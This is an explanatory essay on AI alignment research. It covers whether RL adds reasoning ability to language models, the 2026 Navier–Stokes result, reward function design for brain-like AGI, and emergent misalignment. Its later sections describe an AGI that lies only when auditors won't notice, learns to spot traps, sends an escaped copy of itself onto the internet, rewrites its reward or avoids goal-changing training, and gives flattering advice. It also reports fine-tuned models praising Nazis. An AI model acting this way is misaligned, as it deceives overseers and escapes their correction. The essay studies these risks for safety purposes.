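*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) lets a model solve problems that its base model can't. It compared models by pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k tries. The mathematics experiments covered six sets of problems and several open models, including versions of Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters.

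The RL-trained models did better on the first try, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of tries. On a problem set called Minerva, the largest base model solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 tries than its RL-trained version did. Results were similar on programming and visual problems.

RL can raise a model's average score on one try while lowering its score over many tries. Suppose a base model has a 1% chance of solving each of two problems on a single try, and RL raises the first chance to 90% but reduces the second to zero. The average score on one try rises from 1% to 45%. With 128 tries, however, the base model has a 72% chance of solving each problem at least once, while the RL-trained model almost always solves the first and never solves the second, so the average score falls from 72% to 50%.

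The researchers checked whether the base model reached its correct answers by reasoning or by guessing. They read its correct answers to the 25 hardest problems it could solve in a set of school-level questions, and for 24 of them at least one answer had sound reasoning. They also found that further RL narrowed the range of problems a model could solve. In one run, first-try success on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while success within 256 tries fell.

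Distillation from DeepSeek-R1 did extend what a model could solve, which shows that imitation can pass on an ability. This seems to favour Byrnes's view that new abilities come from imitation, but R1 owed much of its own reasoning ability to large-scale RL, so the result doesn't settle whether RL helped create the ability that was passed on.

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, changed how they sampled answers from a base model without changing its weights. Their method raises the probability of each whole answer to the fourth power and rescales, which favours answers that were already likely. If a model gives one answer a probability of 0.6 and its only alternative 0.4, the new probabilities are about 0.84 and 0.16. They reported first-try results comparable to RL, and sometimes better. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Where You Struggle*, made the method up to 12.6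 times faster. With their version, the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 75.8% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems.

A retest in October 2026 was less favourable to the idea that base models already have everything RL brings out. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) compared Karan and Du's method with RL on newer models. The scores for Qwen3-8B-Base on MATH-500 were:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
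| Base model, ordinary sampling | 76.0% |
| Base model, Karan and Du's method | 78.5% |
| Base model, borrowing some of the RL-trained model's choices | 87.7% |
| RL-trained model | 89.3% |

Karan and Du's method recovered only about a fifth of the gain from RL. Using the RL-trained model's choices at a small fraction of positions in the text recovered almost nine-tenths. On harder competition problems, Karan and Du's method scored roughly 5 to 14 points lower than RL. These results apply to the settings and answer lengths tested, but they suggest that RL changes only a few of a model's decisions and that these changes greatly affect its performance.

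Venhoff and colleagues reached a compatible conclusion in 2025 by examining the internals of networks. As Byrnes describes their work, a base model can already backtrack or question an assumption, and RL mainly teaches it when to do each. That would explain why so few choices matter so much. It would also let RL teach a model when to deceive someone, since the base model's training data includes many examples of how to do it.

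The main evidence on the other side in 2025 came from *ProRL*, an Nvidia paper by Liu and colleagues. It reported that long RL training on unfamiliar kinds of task produced models that could solve problems the base model always failed. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that RL can give a model abilities its base model lacks, in this case when the training problems are carefully ordered.

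Byrnes isn't convinced that *ProRL* found new abilities. Suppose a solution needs 20 correct steps and the base model gets each one right 10% of the time. It will succeed about once in 10²⁰ tries, which is effectively never. If RL raises the success rate on each step to 95%, the model will solve the problem about 36% of the time. Byrnes wouldn't call that a new solution, because the base model could already take each step.

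This is a fair description of what RL might have done, but it offers little reassurance about safety. If the base model would commit a 20-step fraud once in 10²⁰ tries and RL raises that rate to one in three, the fraud is a new danger, even if each step appears somewhere in human writing.

Byrnes also warns against relying too much on these early experiments, because they used open models and older training methods. One commenter on his July post guessed that Venhoff and colleagues' finding was true of early RLVR models but explains less and less about newer ones.

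### How much of the training is RL

Public figures for RL's share of training compute at the leading companies are rough. Byrnes at first wrote that he vaguely remembered hearing that RLVR took more than half. He changed this to 20% after a commenter reported that an AI system had guessed that figure from public models and some inference. He still says the true share could be above 50%.

Even an accurate figure wouldn't show how much RL contributes, because RL uses a lot of computation to deliver very little information. A model may write a million tokens while attempting a long task and learn only whether it succeeded, which is at most one bit. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that RL yields about a millionth as much information per unit of computation as pretraining. It also cautions that such figures measure the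 most a model could learn, which may differ from what it does learn.

One commenter asked Byrnes why companies would spend a fifth of their compute on RL if it is so inefficient. Another answered that pretraining has diminishing returns, estimating that ten times as much compute removes only about 11% of the prediction error that further training could still remove. Byrnes replied that RL makes a small change to the model that greatly improves the things companies care about. He also reworded a heading in his post. He had originally written that an hour of RL contributes far less to a model's capabilities than an hour of imitation, but now claims there only that RL conveys far less information. This is a significant concession, since he no longer infers in the heading that less information means less capability.

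Beren Millidge's *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) explains how RL can produce strong gains, sometimes after as few as ten training steps, even though it gives a model much less information than pretraining does. All of the information from RL is about whether a task succeeds, while pretraining corrects the model on every token, including many that make no difference to success. Training a model to imitate its own successful attempts works less well than RL, even though it also provides a correction at every token.

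On this account, RL also needs a strong base model, because it supplies too little information to teach language from scratch. It can move a model a short distance in a precise direction. Millidge adds that in a large model, a small change to the weights can cause a large change in behaviour.

Byrnes also argues that imitation remains important because people can still mostly read the reasoning that models write out before they answer, though it is sometimes odd. RLVR normally scores only the final answer, so nothing in it keeps this reasoning readable. If RL had transformed the models, Byrnes would expect the reasoning to have drifted towards strings of apparently random tokens.

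A commenter objected that readable notes can hide unfamiliar thinking. Human mathematicians often say they can't put their insights into words, yet they write their proofs in ordinary terms. Byrnes agreed that RL could have given models some new concepts, and maintained only that it hadn't changed the models completely. Readable reasoning supports that more modest claim, but it is weak evidence about a model's goals, because a ruthless plan can also be written in clear English.

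Imitation and reinforcement learning (RL) have also become harder to separate. One commenter described a method in which a person gives a model hints until it solves a problem, and developers then delete the hints and train the model to imitate the transcript. This is mathematically imitation, but the transcript came partly from a person and partly from the model's own attempts to solve the problem. Byrnes counts training on transcripts from another company's RL-trained model as RL. Any percentage given for imitation therefore depends partly on how one classifies such cases.

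### What the 2026 mathematics results show

Byrnes also holds that imitation can't take a system far beyond what humans already know. For about 90 years, mathematicians had been trying to find out whether the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, allow a smoothly moving fluid to reach infinite speed in a finite time. On 8 September 2026, about six weeks after Byrnes's July post, OpenAI published a proof by its system that they do, when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

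OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents worked on the proof at the same time, sending each other messages, running code and reading a stored copy of the internet. They found the solution about 88 hours after the first agents started, by which time they had written about 130 billion tokens. Another model then took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The effort cost millions of dollars, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

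No human had found this answer for the model to copy, so imitation doesn't limit a language-model system to what people already know. The result also makes it harder to hold both of Byrnes's claims, that language models get their abilities mostly from imitation and that imitation can't go far beyond human knowledge. If the ability behind the proof came mostly from imitation, then imitation can go further than he suggested. If it came mostly from RL and a huge search, then imitation explains less of what the best systems can do than he claimed. OpenAI didn't say in its announcement how much of the model's training was RL, so outsiders can't tell which claim to revise.

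Byrnes can keep both claims by setting a high standard for "far beyond". He had discussed earlier results, including an OpenAI model's solution to a 1946 problem of Paul Erdős, which Smithsonian Magazine's *AI may have solved a longstanding math problem* also mentions. In his view, mathematicians can understand such proofs fairly quickly using concepts they already have or can get from textbooks. He contrasts this with how people built number theory from nothing over 200 years, and with how AlphaZero surpassed centuries of human knowledge of chess and Go in 72-hour training runs.

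The contrast is fair if the question is whether language models could build a civilisation's worth of science on their own. The Navier–Stokes proof doesn't show that they could. But very few human mathematicians have founded a field either, and language models could fall short of this standard and still do most of what individual scientists do. A limit that high would provide much less protection than a limit near existing human knowledge.

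### Tasks that a computer can't check

Mathematics suits these systems because a computer can check a proof. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 tries is useful if a checker can pick out the success. If someone asks the same model 1,000 times for a company strategy, or whether another AI is safe, they may get one excellent answer and 999 plausible bad ones, with no reliable way to tell them apart. Large searches can therefore achieve much more in mathematics than in these areas.

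Byrnes expects language models to do best where they have both human examples to learn from and automatic checks on their work, as in debugging software. In July he thought it was still unclear whether automatic checks alone could take a model far from anything people had thought about. The Navier–Stokes agents had both advantages, including a large mathematical literature to draw on.

A related proof is a small example of the difference that checking makes, because language models met a standard that a computer could check but fell well short of one that only a reader could judge. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, used the models to prove a result about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. Scientific American reports that the proof passed its check in Lean, but Buckmaster found the models' English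 explanation barely readable. The two men began working through the steps and rewriting them for other researchers.

This is a single case, and developers could use RLHF to train models to explain proofs better. The OpenAI agents also needed to judge which half-formed ideas were worth more work. Lean can verify a finished proof, but it can't provide that judgement. OpenAI's staff helped with such choices. They moved agents to Navier–Stokes from other problems after a smaller group had solved a question about the Euler equations, and they used an AI tool to pass the most useful ideas between groups. It is therefore unclear how well the agents would have chosen by themselves.

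## Whether a reward function can be written that makes an AI care about people

A language model can still draw on human text no matter how much RL its developers add, but programmers would influence a brain-like AGI's motives mainly through the code of its reward function. Byrnes writes in *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* that "no one knows" what that code should be.

### Why code has no common sense

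The Coast Runners boat circled to collect points, and a program called PlayFun paused Tetris to avoid losing. Both did what their rewards favoured. A person usually has to race well to score points, and has to place the blocks well to avoid losing. The programmers relied on this but did not write either requirement into the rewards.

Byrnes recalls in *Foom & Doom 2* that stories about an AI that takes every wish literally went out of fashion after ChatGPT appeared. They began to look silly because a chatbot gives ordinary help to someone who asks how to make paperclips. It responds sensibly because it learned from text by people who understand such requests. A reward function, however, is code rather than a request. It returns a number, and training strengthens whatever led to a high number, regardless of what the programmers meant.

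A brain-like AGI would probably know what they meant. But as with Ahmed in the ice cream queue, knowing what other people want would not give it a reason to act on that knowledge.

### Why punishing lies may teach an AI to hide them

Byrnes calls a reward function behaviorist if it depends only on what an observer could see from outside, such as the agent's actions and their results. The name comes from behaviorism, a school of psychology that studied what animals do and refused to discuss their thoughts. A game score is behaviorist. So is the reward in RLHF, because the reward model sees only the text the language model wrote. *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (Byrnes, 2025) argues that nearly every reward function in the research literature is behaviorist, and that all of these would eventually make a brain-like AGI scheme. Byrnes thinks the same would apply to language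 models if their abilities came overwhelmingly from RL.

The difficulty is that a behaviorist reward function can't punish lying as such. It can punish only the lies that somebody detects.

Suppose an AGI keeps a company's accounts. It gets a reward of 1 whenever it lies about a missed target and loses 10 if an auditor catches the lie, which happens 5% of the time. Lying earns an average reward of 1 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, and honesty earns 0. If the AGI could predict which lies the auditor would catch, it could tell only the others and earn an average of 0.95 per missed target.

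The AGI could learn to do this from reward alone. Suppose the auditor checks only transactions that go through one bank, which are a tenth of the total, and catches half the lies about them, which is again 5% of all lies. Lies about that bank earn 1 − 0.5 × 10 = −4 on average, while lies about the rest earn 1. The value function would learn this difference, much as the coffee robot's value function learned to rate the corridor, and the AGI would tell the truth about that bank and lie about everything else.

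Better detection changes the rewards as follows:

| Detection rate | Always lie | Lie only when nobody will notice | Never lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0 |
| 10% | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 50% | −4 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 99% | −8.9 | 0.01 | 0 |

At detection rates above 10%, lying at every opportunity loses more reward than it gains, and as the rate rises, fewer lies are worth telling. A heavier penalty also helps when the AGI is unsure whether it will be caught. With a penalty of 100, it would have to be more than 99% confident of escaping notice for a lie to be worthwhile. These measures might keep a company's accounts honest for years. But at any detection rate below 100%, an unnoticed lie still earns 1, because the reward function scores it the same as a target the company really met.

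In the comments on *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming*, Byrnes compares the AGI to a small boy who dreams of climbing Everest. His parents can easily keep him off Everest, but to stop him wanting to climb it, they would have to follow him around and keep him off every hill, tree and climbing frame.

Developers can also set traps by staging a chance to break the rules and punishing the AGI for taking it. Byrnes recommends traps as a check but doubts that they would change what the AGI wants. A prisoner who has suffered for several failed escapes still wants to leave, and he will if a riot kills the guards and the door is open. Each trap would also teach the AGI to recognize traps, just as someone who buys a bad scone still likes good scones and gets better at choosing them.

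The prisoner is an imperfect comparison because he wanted freedom before anyone punished him, whereas an AGI that faced traps from the start of training might never come to like breaking rules. Byrnes answers that no monitoring is perfect, so some early violations would succeed and earn reward. That seems likely for small deceptions, such as leaving an awkward detail out of a report, but is less obvious for serious ones, which a weak AGI would seldom manage to hide.

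Byrnes argues that an AI could learn "follow the rules unless nobody is looking" even though "follow the rules" is simpler. An exception that reliably earns reward is worth learning, even if it complicates the rule. For example, MuZero's value function can learn that touching a ghost in Pac-Man is bad except when the ghost has turned blue.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, hopes to use a reward function that gets smarter along with the agent it trains. Byrnes isn't sure what Christiano has in mind, but grants that AI assistants that watched for misconduct might stop an agent from going from flattery to manipulation. He still expects the agent to want to commit whatever misconduct the assistants fail to catch.

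Byrnes extends the argument from small lies to a takeover by pointing out that a secret copy of the AGI on the internet could help with almost any goal. This "friend on the outside" could buy more computing power for an AGI that wants to win video games, or hire ghostwriters for one that wants to write a great scientific paper. Byrnes admits that the argument isn't conclusive, because RL often misses the best strategy available. It is also weaker than the argument about lying. The accounting AGI has thousands of lies to learn from, but it has never tried making an escaped copy, so it would have to work out the benefits by planning, and the danger depends on how well it can do that.

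### Rewards that respond to thoughts

A non-behaviorist reward function also takes the agent's thoughts into account. RL researchers already use one kind, a curiosity reward for encountering something new, but Byrnes thinks curiosity makes alignment harder. So a reward function can take thoughts into account and still be unsafe if it responds to the wrong ones.

Byrnes believes that human kindness depends on rewards of this type. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (Byrnes, 2026), published in July, describes four of them:

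| How the person regards somebody | Thinking about that somebody's feelings | Thinking about that somebody's opinion of the person |
|---|---|---|
| As a friend | Sympathy Reward: it feels good if the friend is happy and bad if the friend suffers | Approval Reward: it feels good if the friend is pleased with the person |
| As an enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: it feels good if the enemy suffers | Provocation Reward: it feels good to annoy the enemy |

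These rewards don't depend on anyone finding out what the person did, so they would explain why Alice, the nurse snowed in with her dying daughter, comforts her even though nobody will ever know.

The accounting example shows why this might solve the problem. Suppose the AGI loses 2 points of reward whenever it lies while aware that it is deceiving a friend. An unnoticed lie then earns 1 − 2 = −1, so honesty earns more reward even if the auditor never checks.

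To build such a reward, programmers would first need the AGI to have concepts of human emotions that their code could recognise. The AGI would form these concepts by itself if it watched enough people, for instance on YouTube, but somebody would have to find them among its learned connections and label them. Programmers could instead give the AGI humanlike emotions and copy how the brain labels them. Byrnes leans towards searching for the concepts, and says either method would benefit from a detailed model of human emotions, which nobody has.

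The AGI would also have to use these concepts when it met people. Byrnes suggests rewarding it for paying attention to them, using ordinary machine-learning classifiers to detect faces and speech. The AGI could then get Sympathy Reward from watching videos, but Approval Reward would require live conversation in which a person asks for help and is visibly pleased to get it. The programmers could choose whom the AGI admired.

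Byrnes guesses in *Foom & Doom 2* that the human genome specifies compassion and norm-following with the equivalent of a few dozen to a few hundred lines of code. If so, the reward function might be short, but it could still take a very long time to find. Most of the work would be connecting it to concepts that the AGI had learned for itself.

### How a compassionate reward could fail

An agent can game a reward based on its thoughts by changing how it thinks. If the code detects the thought of deceiving a friend with probability q, an unnoticed lie earns 1 − 2q on average, which is positive when q is below 0.5. An AGI that came to think of its lies as "simplifying the report" might reduce q to 0.1 and earn an average of 0.8 per unnoticed lie. It wouldn't have to plan this, because RL would strengthen any way of thinking that avoided the penalty.

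People seem to do something similar. Byrnes writes that we constantly decide, mostly without noticing, whether to empathise with somebody or shut them out, and that the decision depends partly on which feels better. A thought-reading reward has one advantage over an auditor, because a deliberate plan to fool it is itself a thought that it might detect. But this doesn't protect against a habit that forms gradually.

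The programmers could keep correcting the code with new examples, but Byrnes doubts this would work forever. New technologies would eventually create situations where the labels no longer matched what the programmers intended. If they stopped correcting the code, the AGI's concepts would go on changing until the old labels meant something else. He calls this the "visceral reaction updating dilemma" and tentatively favors continuing the corrections.

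Even a reward that worked as designed could be dangerous. Sympathy Reward alone gives the AGI a reason to maximize people's pleasure, perhaps by keeping everyone drugged. Byrnes expects Approval Reward to counteract this by making the AGI proud of respecting people's wishes. He reasons that sympathy would override everything else if it were very strong and do nothing if it were very weak, so some strength in between should work.

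That doesn't follow if the AGI keeps finding more extreme plans. Suppose doing somebody's gardening gives them 1 unit of pleasure and takes the AGI 0.05 units of effort, while drugging them gives them 100 units of pleasure and loses the AGI 10 units of pride. If the AGI's sympathy multiplies their pleasure by w, gardening is worthwhile when w is above 0.05, and drugging when w is above 0.1. Between those values, the AGI gardens and doesn't drug anyone. If it then invents a drug that gives 1,000 units of pleasure for the same loss of pride, drugging becomes worthwhile when w is above 0.01, so any w high enough to make the AGI garden is also high enough to make it drug people. Byrnes could reply that the AGI would be more ashamed of using the worse drug, and the plan does seem to need pride that grows with the temptation.

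Approval Reward has its own weakness, which is that people behave well partly because they might get caught, and a superintelligence could be certain that it wouldn't. It could also brainwash everybody into adoring it. In the July notes, Byrnes first traces his own honesty to a mental image of someone catching him in a lie. But he also notices that he will publicly annoy people by disagreeing with them when he is sure he's right, so he concludes that what he fears is failing to be honest and correct. People can also want to deserve the approval of Jesus or a cartoon character, whom they can't brainwash.

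These examples show that people can value more than the reactions of those around them, but not that such pride would survive absolute power. Byrnes mentions that Lee Kuan Yew, who led Singapore, stayed fairly sane and humble through 30 years of great power, but Lee never had absolute power, and many other rulers have behaved much worse. Byrnes concludes that motives of this kind can be robust, but only in the right setup.

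Human drives also produce cruelty. Byrnes would leave out Schadenfreude Reward and Provocation Reward by having the AGI treat everybody as a friend, and he points out that it could still oppose bullies out of sympathy for their victims. But the circuit he proposes works by briefly simulating what another person feels, and an AGI without spite might simulate spiteful people badly. It might therefore need a little spite, perhaps only during training.

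An AGI without spite could still be indifferent to people. Most people feel nothing for bacteria, and they disagree about whether to care about flies and bees. An AGI whose sympathy didn't extend to people could treat them as people treat bacteria, and one whose sympathy extended too far might spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears. The human brain seems to decide such cases using rough cues, such as faces and voices, and then a great deal of cultural influence. Programmers could tune the cues more easily than they could tune the cultural influence.

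### Mistakes that later rewards cannot correct

A reward function can give the right reward every time and still produce the wrong goal. Suppose the AGI wants approval from a man called Hugh, who approves of honest answers and isn't fooled during training. Being honest and seeming honest then earn the same reward. Byrnes expects the AGI to learn to seem honest first, because how it comes across affects Hugh's immediate reaction and is therefore easier to predict.

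If the AGI later deceives Hugh and he finds out, the loss of reward should help correct its goal. But if the AGI does something irreversible, the reward signal comes only after the damage is done.

An AGI might wrongly rate "send a copy of myself onto the internet" at 5 when its reward function gives −100 for doing so. If it sends the copy, then with a learning rate of 0.5 and no later rewards, the rating falls to 5 + 0.5 × [−100 − 5] = −47.5. The lower rating makes the AGI less likely to do this again, but the copy is still on the internet. If the AGI instead rewrites its reward function to give 100 for the same act, the update raises the rating to 5 + 0.5 × [100 − 5] = 52.5, which reinforces the mistake.

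Someone who never tries an addictive drug never receives the reward that would make them want more of it. An AGI could similarly avoid conversations, tests or tasks that it expected to change its goals. This would preserve good goals as effectively as bad ones, so programmers might hope to instil honesty and then stop the updates before the AGI discovered the advantages of faking it. Byrnes doubts this would work because he expects the AGI to learn to fake honesty before it becomes honest.

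### The state of reward function design

In 2025, Byrnes called for researchers to establish reward function design as a field. The RL textbooks he knows cover in detail how an agent should pursue a reward, but have little on which rewards would make it kind. Looking back in December 2025, he said that his earlier neuroscience research had gone quickly, but that trying to apply it to alignment had been like wading through waist-deep mud.

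By July 2026 Byrnes had a favourite plan, though he wrote, "I hate it and expect it to fail". It is based on how people come to take pride in things. A man might become a proud wine connoisseur because his friends admire connoisseurs. Or he might love wine, come to admire others who love it, and then want to be like them. Byrnes thinks the second path is more promising for an AGI. If an AGI found confusion unpleasant and understanding delightful, it might come to take pride in working out the truth and telling people, even when they didn't want to hear it. It could then advise humanity on how to survive more dangerous AIs.

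Byrnes recognises his own temperament in this design, and admits that this may be part of its appeal. He is also unsure how a love of understanding leads to honesty in people. That love would not be enough by itself, because a ruthless agent also benefits from understanding things.

Some researchers think programmers could aim for something less human than compassion. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that an AI's motives need only combine to make it behave safely whenever it has a dangerous option. This aim is more modest, and it might not require programmers to reproduce human emotions. The essay acknowledges that an AI with long-term goals might still find a harmful plan that its other motives don't rule out.

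A commenter on the July notes proposed making AIs averse to risk, an idea that William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley have developed. An AI that gains little extra satisfaction beyond a modest sum should prefer a small guaranteed payment to a gamble on world domination, regardless of its other goals.

Byrnes replied with a case in which a company offers such an AI $500 for advice on stopping a rival's rogue superintelligence. The AI can try to seize power, with a 50% chance of success. It can give flattering advice that will fail, and keep the $500 until the rogue AI destroys everything. Or it can give honest advice, which the company may reject without paying. The more the AI prefers a certain $500 to a risky rebellion, the more it also prefers flattery to honesty. The commenter answered that the method is cheap enough for every company to adopt, so there need be no rogue AI. That would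 remove the problem in Byrnes's example only if everyone did adopt it.

In his December 2026 research review, Byrnes joked that a reliably beneficial way to reduce AI risk is a mythical animal. In July, he had proposed studying why people's personalities differ as the next step. He believes that much of the difference comes from genes that set the strength of each inborn drive, as numbers in a reward function would set the strength of an AGI's drives. If researchers could work out which settings make some people scrupulously honest and others eager to please, programmers would have a better idea of what to write in the reward function.

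## Whether learned values carry over to new situations as human values do

A reward function that makes an AI honest in training is of little use if the AI stops being honest in new situations. People's values mostly do carry over. A child who learns not to take other children's sweets usually becomes an adult who doesn't take other people's cars, although nobody ever punished the child for taking a car. Whether an AI's values would carry over in the same way depends on three things that are easy to confuse.

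The coffee robot that removed a full cup from a colleague's desk might *have* the concept of ownership, meaning that it can tell whose cup is whose. It might also *extend* the concept as people do, treating a cup left beside the machine since yesterday as abandoned, but not a cup whose owner has gone to answer the door. And it might be *moved* by the concept, leaving the coffee alone because it belongs to the colleague. A robot could have the concept and extend it exactly as people do, but still take the coffee because the concept doesn't move it.

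Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes on this in a personal capacity, argues in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* that an AI's values need to carry over from safe tests to the first dangerous situation. They also need to extend to cases that nobody has thought about, which a world transformed by AI will raise. People don't provide a fixed standard for how values should extend, because they also change their minds. For example, someone who thinks eating meat is fine may later decide that it is wrong.

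The two kinds of AI could be expected to share different things with people:

| | Language model | Brain-like AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Having human concepts | Likely, because human text is full of them | Likely, because it would learn about the same world by the same method |
| Extending them as people do | Often, where people have written about similar cases | Likely for physical objects, less certain for social and moral concepts |
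| Being moved by them | To the extent that it still imitates people | Only if its reward function supplies the motive |

### What brain scans show about language models

Several groups have compared the insides of language models with the insides of people's heads. In the usual method, volunteers read sentences in a scanner, and researchers feed the same sentences to a model. They then fit a formula

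ŷ = Wx + b

where x is the model's internal activity, ŷ is the predicted brain response, and W and b are numbers chosen to make the predictions as accurate as possible. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual responses to sentences left out of the fitting.

*Instruction-tuning Aligns LLMs to the Human Brain* (Aw, Montariol and colleagues, 2023) scored 25 models this way, eight of them plain pretrained models and 17 further trained to follow instructions. Instruction tuning raised the score by 6.2% on average, but it generally didn't make the models better at predicting which words slow human readers down. The score rose much more reliably with model size (a correlation of 0.95) and general knowledge (0.81).

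Gao, Ma and colleagues, in *Increasing alignment of large language models with language processing*, found no benefit from instruction tuning. They used brain scans and eye movements from 50 people reading science articles, and larger models again matched the human data better. Their results may differ from those of Aw and colleagues because they compared people with the models' attention patterns, which record how much each word draws on earlier ones, whereas Aw and colleagues used the activity of whole layers.

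Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Divergences between Language Models and Human Brains*, found that the sentences for which a language model predicted brain activity worst tended to involve social and emotional understanding or physical common sense. This weakness matters for alignment. The sentences came mainly from a chapter of *Harry Potter*. Fine-tuning the model on questions about people's feelings narrowed the gap, which suggests that it had lacked knowledge. But the main model, GPT-2 XL, is tiny by current standards, and newer ones may do better.

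Even a perfect brain score wouldn't show that a model has human motives. Two people can understand an account of a betrayal equally well, while one is horrified and the other plans to imitate it. Instruction tuning can turn a text-continuer into an assistant, yet it changes the brain score by at most a few per cent, so the score is poor at detecting the changes that matter for alignment. The score seems to track skill with language. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) reports that models deliberately trained to lose their match to the brain got worse at linguistic tasks.

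One result bears more directly on motives, because choices reflect what people want. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* describes Centaur, a language model fine-tuned to reproduce people's choices in psychology experiments. When 94 people made choices in a laboratory game, Centaur's internal activity predicted their brain activity better than did the internal activity of Llama, the model it was built from. However, the game gave nobody the chance to betray anyone.

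### What the same learning method would and wouldn't share

If the cortex learns its concepts from scratch, a brain-like AGI that uses the same algorithm and has similar experience should learn similar concepts, because "cup", "promise" and "angry" help predict the world that people live in. It would come to understand people's feelings for the same reason, but it wouldn't necessarily share them.

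A brain-like AGI's concepts would still differ from ours where drives, bodies and upbringing shape them. Parents learn to tell a hungry cry from a tired one because the difference matters to them, and an agent with other drives would learn fine distinctions about other things. Byrnes expects developers to give AGIs drives unlike any human's unless they work hard to learn how to avoid it. Such a drive might make producing paperclips as basic a goal for an AGI as avoiding pain is for us.

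Having a body helps people apply concepts to new situations. Someone deciding whether a new kind of restraint is cruel can imagine wearing it. An AGI that had never felt pain would have to compare the restraint with known cases, and might misjudge a device unlike any of them. Children also learn by using concepts with other people and being corrected. A boy who takes his sister's bike without asking and says he "borrowed" it soon learns that borrowing requires permission. An AGI that learned from videos would mostly watch other people being corrected.

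Byrnes argues for some optimism in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, because if people are capable of bringing about a good future, then sufficiently human-like AGIs probably are too, and if people aren't, there was no hope anyway. The argument depends almost entirely on what counts as "sufficiently" human-like. Another researcher suggested to Byrnes that human limitations may themselves shape our moral concepts, so a design that is trustworthy at human level might not be with ten times the resources. Byrnes replied that people with a remarkable knack for inventing things don't seem to have worse motives than anyone else. This is somewhat reassuring about differences in ability among humans, but the concern was about AGIs beyond the human range.

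### How insecure code produced a villain

The best-known evidence on how a language model's values carry over was found by accident. In 2025, Jan Betley, a researcher at the nonprofit Truthful AI, and several colleagues fine-tuned models on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers a request for code with code that has a security flaw. The examples didn't label the code as flawed. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) reports that the models' answers then included praise for the Nazis and a wish to enslave humanity. One model suggested muffins laced with antifreeze in response to a question about what to do about an annoying husband.

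Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. After the fine-tuning, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on a selected set of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set. Without it, GPT-4o almost never did. The smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo had lower rates, and GPT-4o mini gave misaligned answers only when asked for code. Open models from other developers also became misaligned. A team at Imperial College London later got malicious answers 40% of the time by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports tips.

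*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that in control experiments, training on secure code had no such effect, and neither did training on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. The effect therefore apparently depended on both the flaws in the code and the reason for writing it.

### Learned characters

A popular explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to write as many different characters, and fine-tuning changes which one it writes as. Suppose a model starts with odds of 1 to 99 that its assistant is malicious. A malicious assistant would put a security hole in half its answers, while a decent assistant would do so by mistake in 5%. The malicious assistant is therefore ten times as likely to produce any given insecure example, so training on three of them raises the odds to 1,000 to 99, or about 91%. If the user in those examples asks for insecure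 code for a class, both characters would supply it, so the odds stay at 1 to 99.

The calculation explains both the result and the control, but it is too simple. It implies that 6,000 examples would make the model malicious all the time, and it leaves out a third character, a well-meaning but incompetent programmer, who would explain the bad code just as well.

Better evidence comes from inside the models. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity down into a great many features, each ideally standing for one concept. At OpenAI, they did the following with GPT-4o:

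1. They measured which of 2.1 million features became more active after fine-tuning on bad advice, and kept the top 1,000.
2. They artificially strengthened each of these in the ordinary model, to see which produced misaligned answers.
3. They weakened the same features in the misaligned models, to see which restored good behaviour.
4. They looked up the kinds of text that normally activate the features that passed both tests.

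The most powerful feature normally responds to the speech of morally dubious characters, and several others respond to sarcasm. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. They searched a million web documents for the features' origins and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

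RL can select the same characters. When Wang and colleagues rewarded the reasoning model o3-mini for bad answers, it became misaligned more broadly, and its written reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona". Since RL conveys so little information, they suggest the model already had a compact representation of being bad, which RL only had to select. This supports the earlier suggestion that changing a model's motives may take very few bits. The misalignment was also easy to reverse. Training on about 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated misaligned answers from a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code.

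Two papers challenge the character account. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that a fine-tuned model behaved worse on questions that the original model represented as similar to the training data. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the correlation between a question's distance from the training data and the "evilness" of the response averaged −0.73. When they instead told models to act evil, it averaged −0.08. If fine-tuning had made a model's whole character evil, the model ought to behave about as badly far from its training data as near it. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that the fine-tuning partly damages a model's ability to keep its characters distinct, since misaligned models gave more extreme and less consistent ratings when they answered questionnaires in character.

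These findings fit better with a collection of bad habits and partial characters, each tied to certain contexts, than with one general villainous character that takes over completely.

### Human vices by an inhuman route

Byrnes classes emergent misalignment with the other human vices that language models pick up by imitation. Its content is certainly human, since the praise for Hitler and the poisoned muffins come from our history and crime fiction. But models can generalize to this behavior from training on insecure code, and human programmers don't become Nazis by writing insecure code.

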